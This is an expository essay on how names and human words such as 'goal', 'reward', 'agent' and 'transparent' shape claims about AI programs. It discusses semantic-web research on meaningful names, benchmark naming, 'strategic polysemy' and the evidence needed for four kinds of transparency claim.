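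Naming a part for its purpose is justified when someone has defined that purpose without reference to the program, someone other than the designer has picked the test cases, and the part has passed often enough for the job. SORT and PAY easily meet this standard. If someone edits the code, retrains the network or switches to another language model, the part has to pass the test again to justify its name.

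Names of human abilities can be justified in the same way, but people argue more about their definitions. The ALPAC committee rejected mechanical translation in 1966, when nobody could use the output without considerable editing. According to Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), human translators have recently lost work and been offered editing work on machine translations instead, which pays less but isn't correspondingly easier. Someone who only wants the gist of a letter can reasonably say that the software translates, but a publisher who has to pay an editor for every page still faces much the same problem as ALPAC did.

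### How much the names on the semantic web carry

Developers find mistakes faster when variables have full words for names, which is already a good reason to use them. Names can also carry information about how a program's facts fit together. De Rooij, Beek and colleagues, in *Are Names Meaningful?* (2016), measured this on the semantic web, a very large collection of facts that people publish online in a form that programs can process. Here are three such facts:

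```
item1024  type    Tent
item1024  soldAt  shop72
shop72    type    Store
```

The names are technically arbitrary. De Rooij and colleagues print a second version with the same formal meaning, in which item1024 becomes jufn1024 and Tent becomes Ufou. (The new names aren't quite gensyms, since each letter has moved one place along the alphabet.) They add that the first version would mislead people if it were really about a dinosaur walking through a shallow lake.

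To find out whether real names are arbitrary, they compared each name with two things recorded about its bearer: the classes it belongs to, such as Tent, and the kinds of property it has, such as soldAt. They then measured how many bits it takes to write down the classes or properties, first ignoring the names and then using them. If the names save *k* bits, the chance of that happening when names carry no information is at most

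2⁻ᵏ

Suppose a dataset has 20 tents, whose names all begin with "item", and 20 shops, whose names all begin with "shop". Without the names, recording whether each thing is a tent or a shop takes one bit per thing, or 40 bits. With the names, it takes roughly two bits, one to record the type for each prefix. The saving is 38 bits, and the chance of saving that much if names and types were unrelated is less than one in 200 billion. With only four tents and four shops, the saving would be 6 bits and the chance one in 64, which isn't strong enough evidence to meet the study's 1% standard.

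De Rooij and colleagues ran the test on 544,504 datasets. When a dataset had at least a few hundred facts, the test usually rejected the idea that its names were arbitrary. In many datasets with more than 1,000 facts, a thing's name predicted more than half of the information about its classes or properties, and sometimes nearly all of it. The names helped much less in the datasets with the most varied contents, and the researchers don't know whether the names or the method was responsible. The test can't prove that names are meaningless, because a name that looks random may be a code nobody has deciphered.

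This is weaker support for readable names than it seems. The method groups names by their opening letters, so it would work just as well if every tent began with G1 and every shop with G2. It also compares names with other records, not with the world. If the designer of the heating program gave every listed action a name starting with "harmful", the names would predict the list perfectly, even though the list would still miss half of the harmful actions.

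De Rooij and colleagues also mention guidelines against putting too much meaning into web names, particularly anything that may change, such as "draft" or "private". The same advice applies to words like SAFE and VERIFIED in any program that somebody may edit.

### Human words in current research

Designers can give very different names to similar things. Nolte and colleagues compared the terms that 35 architectures use for stored records of their own processing. The terms include "monitoring buffer", "problem-solving trace", "feeling of confidence", "mental sensation" and "Imaginary Self". The word "trace" appears in 21 of the 35, though they had searched for papers using that word. A reader who knew only the names would probably guess that a program with an "Imaginary Self" does something grander than one with a "monitoring buffer".

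Some of these designers use human terms because they are trying to model human psychology. A name like "episodic memory" is then part of a theory that could be wrong. One family of architectures assigns episodic records to the hippocampus and part of the neocortex, while two others assign them to the prefrontal cortex. PRODIGY's designers, who used the term "problem-solving trace", called any resemblance to human cognition a coincidence.

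Nolte and colleagues call all these records "experiences", which they define as models that a system makes of its own processes and can deliberately inspect. They explicitly exclude what it is like to taste something spicy. A reader can check whether a program meets this definition, but anyone who skips it will probably take "experience" in the ordinary sense.

Test names cause a different problem, because testers use tests to check whether a program deserves to have an ability named in its code. Mitchell argues that AI researchers also give wishful names to their benchmarks, the standard test questions they use to compare programs. Her examples include the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation. By 2021, machines had beaten the human scores on both, and journalists reported that computers were better than people at understanding language. Mitchell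 replies that each benchmark tests a very limited version of the skill it is named after, and that some let programs score well by using statistical patterns in the questions. Language models have improved enormously since then, but a high score still supports only claims about the kind of question in the test.

Training vocabulary also borrows many human words. In reinforcement learning, the "reward" is a number that the training program uses to adjust a model, making whatever produced a high number more likely. The word suggests something the model receives and wants. A model might end up pursuing high numbers, but that would need evidence, and a term like "reinforcement signal" would not imply it. "Agent" can mean just a program that takes actions in a loop, or it can suggest something with its own intentions.

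Terms such as "agent", "introspection" and "alignment" have both a narrow technical meaning and a broad human one. A paper by the philosophers Travis LaCroix and Fintan Mallory and the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni, quoted in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), calls this "strategic polysemy". For example, a company could advertise a model's introspection and, when challenged, say it meant only that the model's output predicts some of its internal measurements. It is easy to show that these terms have two meanings, but harder to show that people exploit this deliberately, as "strategic" implies.

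Bender makes the same complaint about the name of the whole field. She says "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, when John McCarthy coined it in the funding proposal for a 1956 summer project. It tied together a mixed set of problems, appealed to funders and set the group apart from the rival field of cybernetics. She argues that it still doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies, since people use it for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match photographs of faces and generate text. Using one name for all these programs suggests that a single thing can learn to do all these tasks.

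Her history explains why the term is so loose, and she sensibly asks people who use it to give a working definition. Her claim that the systems it covers are all purpose-built is less convincing now that one language model can translate a letter, write a program and solve block puzzles.

### When a human word predicts well

The best defence of these words is that they can help people predict what a program will do. In "Intentional Systems" (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that someone playing against a good chess computer does best to assume that it wants to win and will find a good move, because tracing its code would take far too long. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, whom Mitchell quotes as an example of wishful language, said that AlphaGo's "goal" was to beat the best players and not just mimic them. Knowing this helps an opponent predict that AlphaGo will play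 a move no human expert would choose if the move improves its chances of winning.

The prediction fails outside the game. A person with that goal would study the next opponent, whereas AlphaGo does nothing unless somebody runs it. The prediction can also fail during a game. Early chess programs sometimes gave up pieces to delay a loss beyond the number of moves they could search ahead. To expect this, someone would have needed to know how far the program searched as well as its goal.

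For a large language model, a human word such as "goal" may be the most useful name available. "Next-token predictor" accurately names the mechanism, but it gives people almost no idea of what the model will write. A tester can check whether the human word is more useful by running the reader audit with two descriptions of the same program, one using the human word and one using the mechanism, and comparing how well the two groups predict its behaviour. If the readers given "goal" predict better, the designer has good grounds for using the word, along with a note of the situations the audit covered.

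### Four claims and their evidence

"Transparent" can mean several things, so a tester should replace it with whichever of these claims the evidence supports:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. People can follow the steps | A complete log, and readers who can correctly predict the next step |
| 2. Each step traces to a rule | The rule and facts behind every entry in the log, and reruns in which removing them changes the result |
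| 3. The symbols match the world to a measured degree | An outside assessor's judgements on cases the designer didn't pick, with precision, recall and the number of cases |
| 4. The program has the ability its name suggests | A definition of the ability that people accept without reference to the program, and tests under the conditions in which people will use it |

A program can meet a later claim without meeting an earlier one. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves planning problems about as well as a specialised planner, which is good evidence for the fourth claim about planning, but nobody can trace its steps to rules. The driving system trained on road scenes meets the second claim only in the half of its work where rules connect concepts to actions. No rule connects the picture to RED-LIGHT, so that half needs the third kind of evidence.

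ELIZA meets the first two claims almost perfectly. One of its rules, in an example Bender gives, turns "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?", and another responds to the word "everybody" by asking who in particular the user is thinking of. Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program didn't understand anything. But his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and professional psychologists talked excitedly about using it to make psychotherapy more widely available. They treated it as though it met the fourth claim. It isn't clear how many of them had read the rules, so the story doesn't prove that reading them makes no difference. But it is a reason to state a program's limits openly instead of assuming people will work them out from its rules.

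Here is an invented advertisement for the heating program:

> Our heating assistant is fully transparent. It understands your comfort, weighs up the options and never does anything harmful. You can read every line of its reasoning.

And here is a version that its maker could defend:

> The program chooses actions using three rules, and its log gives the rule and the facts behind every step. With the rules in their current order, it never carries out an action on its harm list. We tried it on 20 actions, of which an outside assessor judged 8 harmful, and 4 of those were on the list. If a harmful action isn't on the list and would warm the room, the program will carry it out.

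The new version leaves out "understands your comfort" because the program only stores the goal that somebody typed in. It also leaves out "weighs up the options" because the program carries out all the permitted actions without comparing them. It mentions the order of the rules because moving rule 3 to the top would let the program burn the chairs. The new version is a worse advertisement, but if any sentence in it were false, a customer could show that.

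Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) recommends this sort of operational language to governments, partly because it helps them buy systems and hold people responsible for them. A buyer could copy the second version into a contract. If the program burns a book, the first version suggests that the assistant made a poor decision, while the second makes it easier to see that the fault lies with whoever left BURN-BOOKS off the list.

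### How far the critique reaches

People who accept McDermott's complaint can still disagree about what it does to a claim of transparency. There are three main answers.

On one view, people who understand a program through its English names don't understand the program, so the claim that it is understandable should be withdrawn. Kambhampati's group comes close to this view in its work on chains of thought, where it wants people to verify the answer and stop treating the text as reasoning. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, a Tech Policy Press essay that Bender co-wrote, calls presenting systems as human-like "misleading at best, deadly at worst". It also argues that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent.

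This answer goes further than McDermott, whose phrase "until proven innocent" implies that a researcher could produce the proof. If no performance could justify the word, test results are irrelevant to it, and the dispute is about how to define intelligence. The answer also dismisses too much when the program is hand-written. Someone who traces DO(LIGHT-STOVE) back through rules 3 and 1 has understood something true, and would have reached the same result if the symbols had been gensyms.

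One answer limits the claim of transparency to control flow, which is the order of the program's steps and what triggers each one. This answer has no well-known advocate, but it follows naturally from the proof that renaming changes nothing. W3C, the organisation that sets web standards, draws a similar line for facts on the semantic web. A fact's formal meaning concerns all possible worlds, while its social meaning concerns the actual one, and names contribute only to the social meaning.

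The paper's warning about names concerns more than style. Professional developers misread replaceChars, and a name in a scaffold's prompt can change what the program does, so a careful reader can't always avoid harm by ignoring the names. Ireson-Paine comes closest to treating the warning as only a matter of style, since he recommends the paper to working programmers largely for its lessons about naming things and avoiding sloppy thinking. Wilks also thought that names weren't the real problem.

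The second answer fits the evidence best, but it needs two corrections. The proof doesn't cover programs that pass their names to a language model, so even a claim about their control flow needs an experiment. The answer is also too strict about the world outside the program, because testing can support the third claim too when a sensor or a clerk links a symbol to things.
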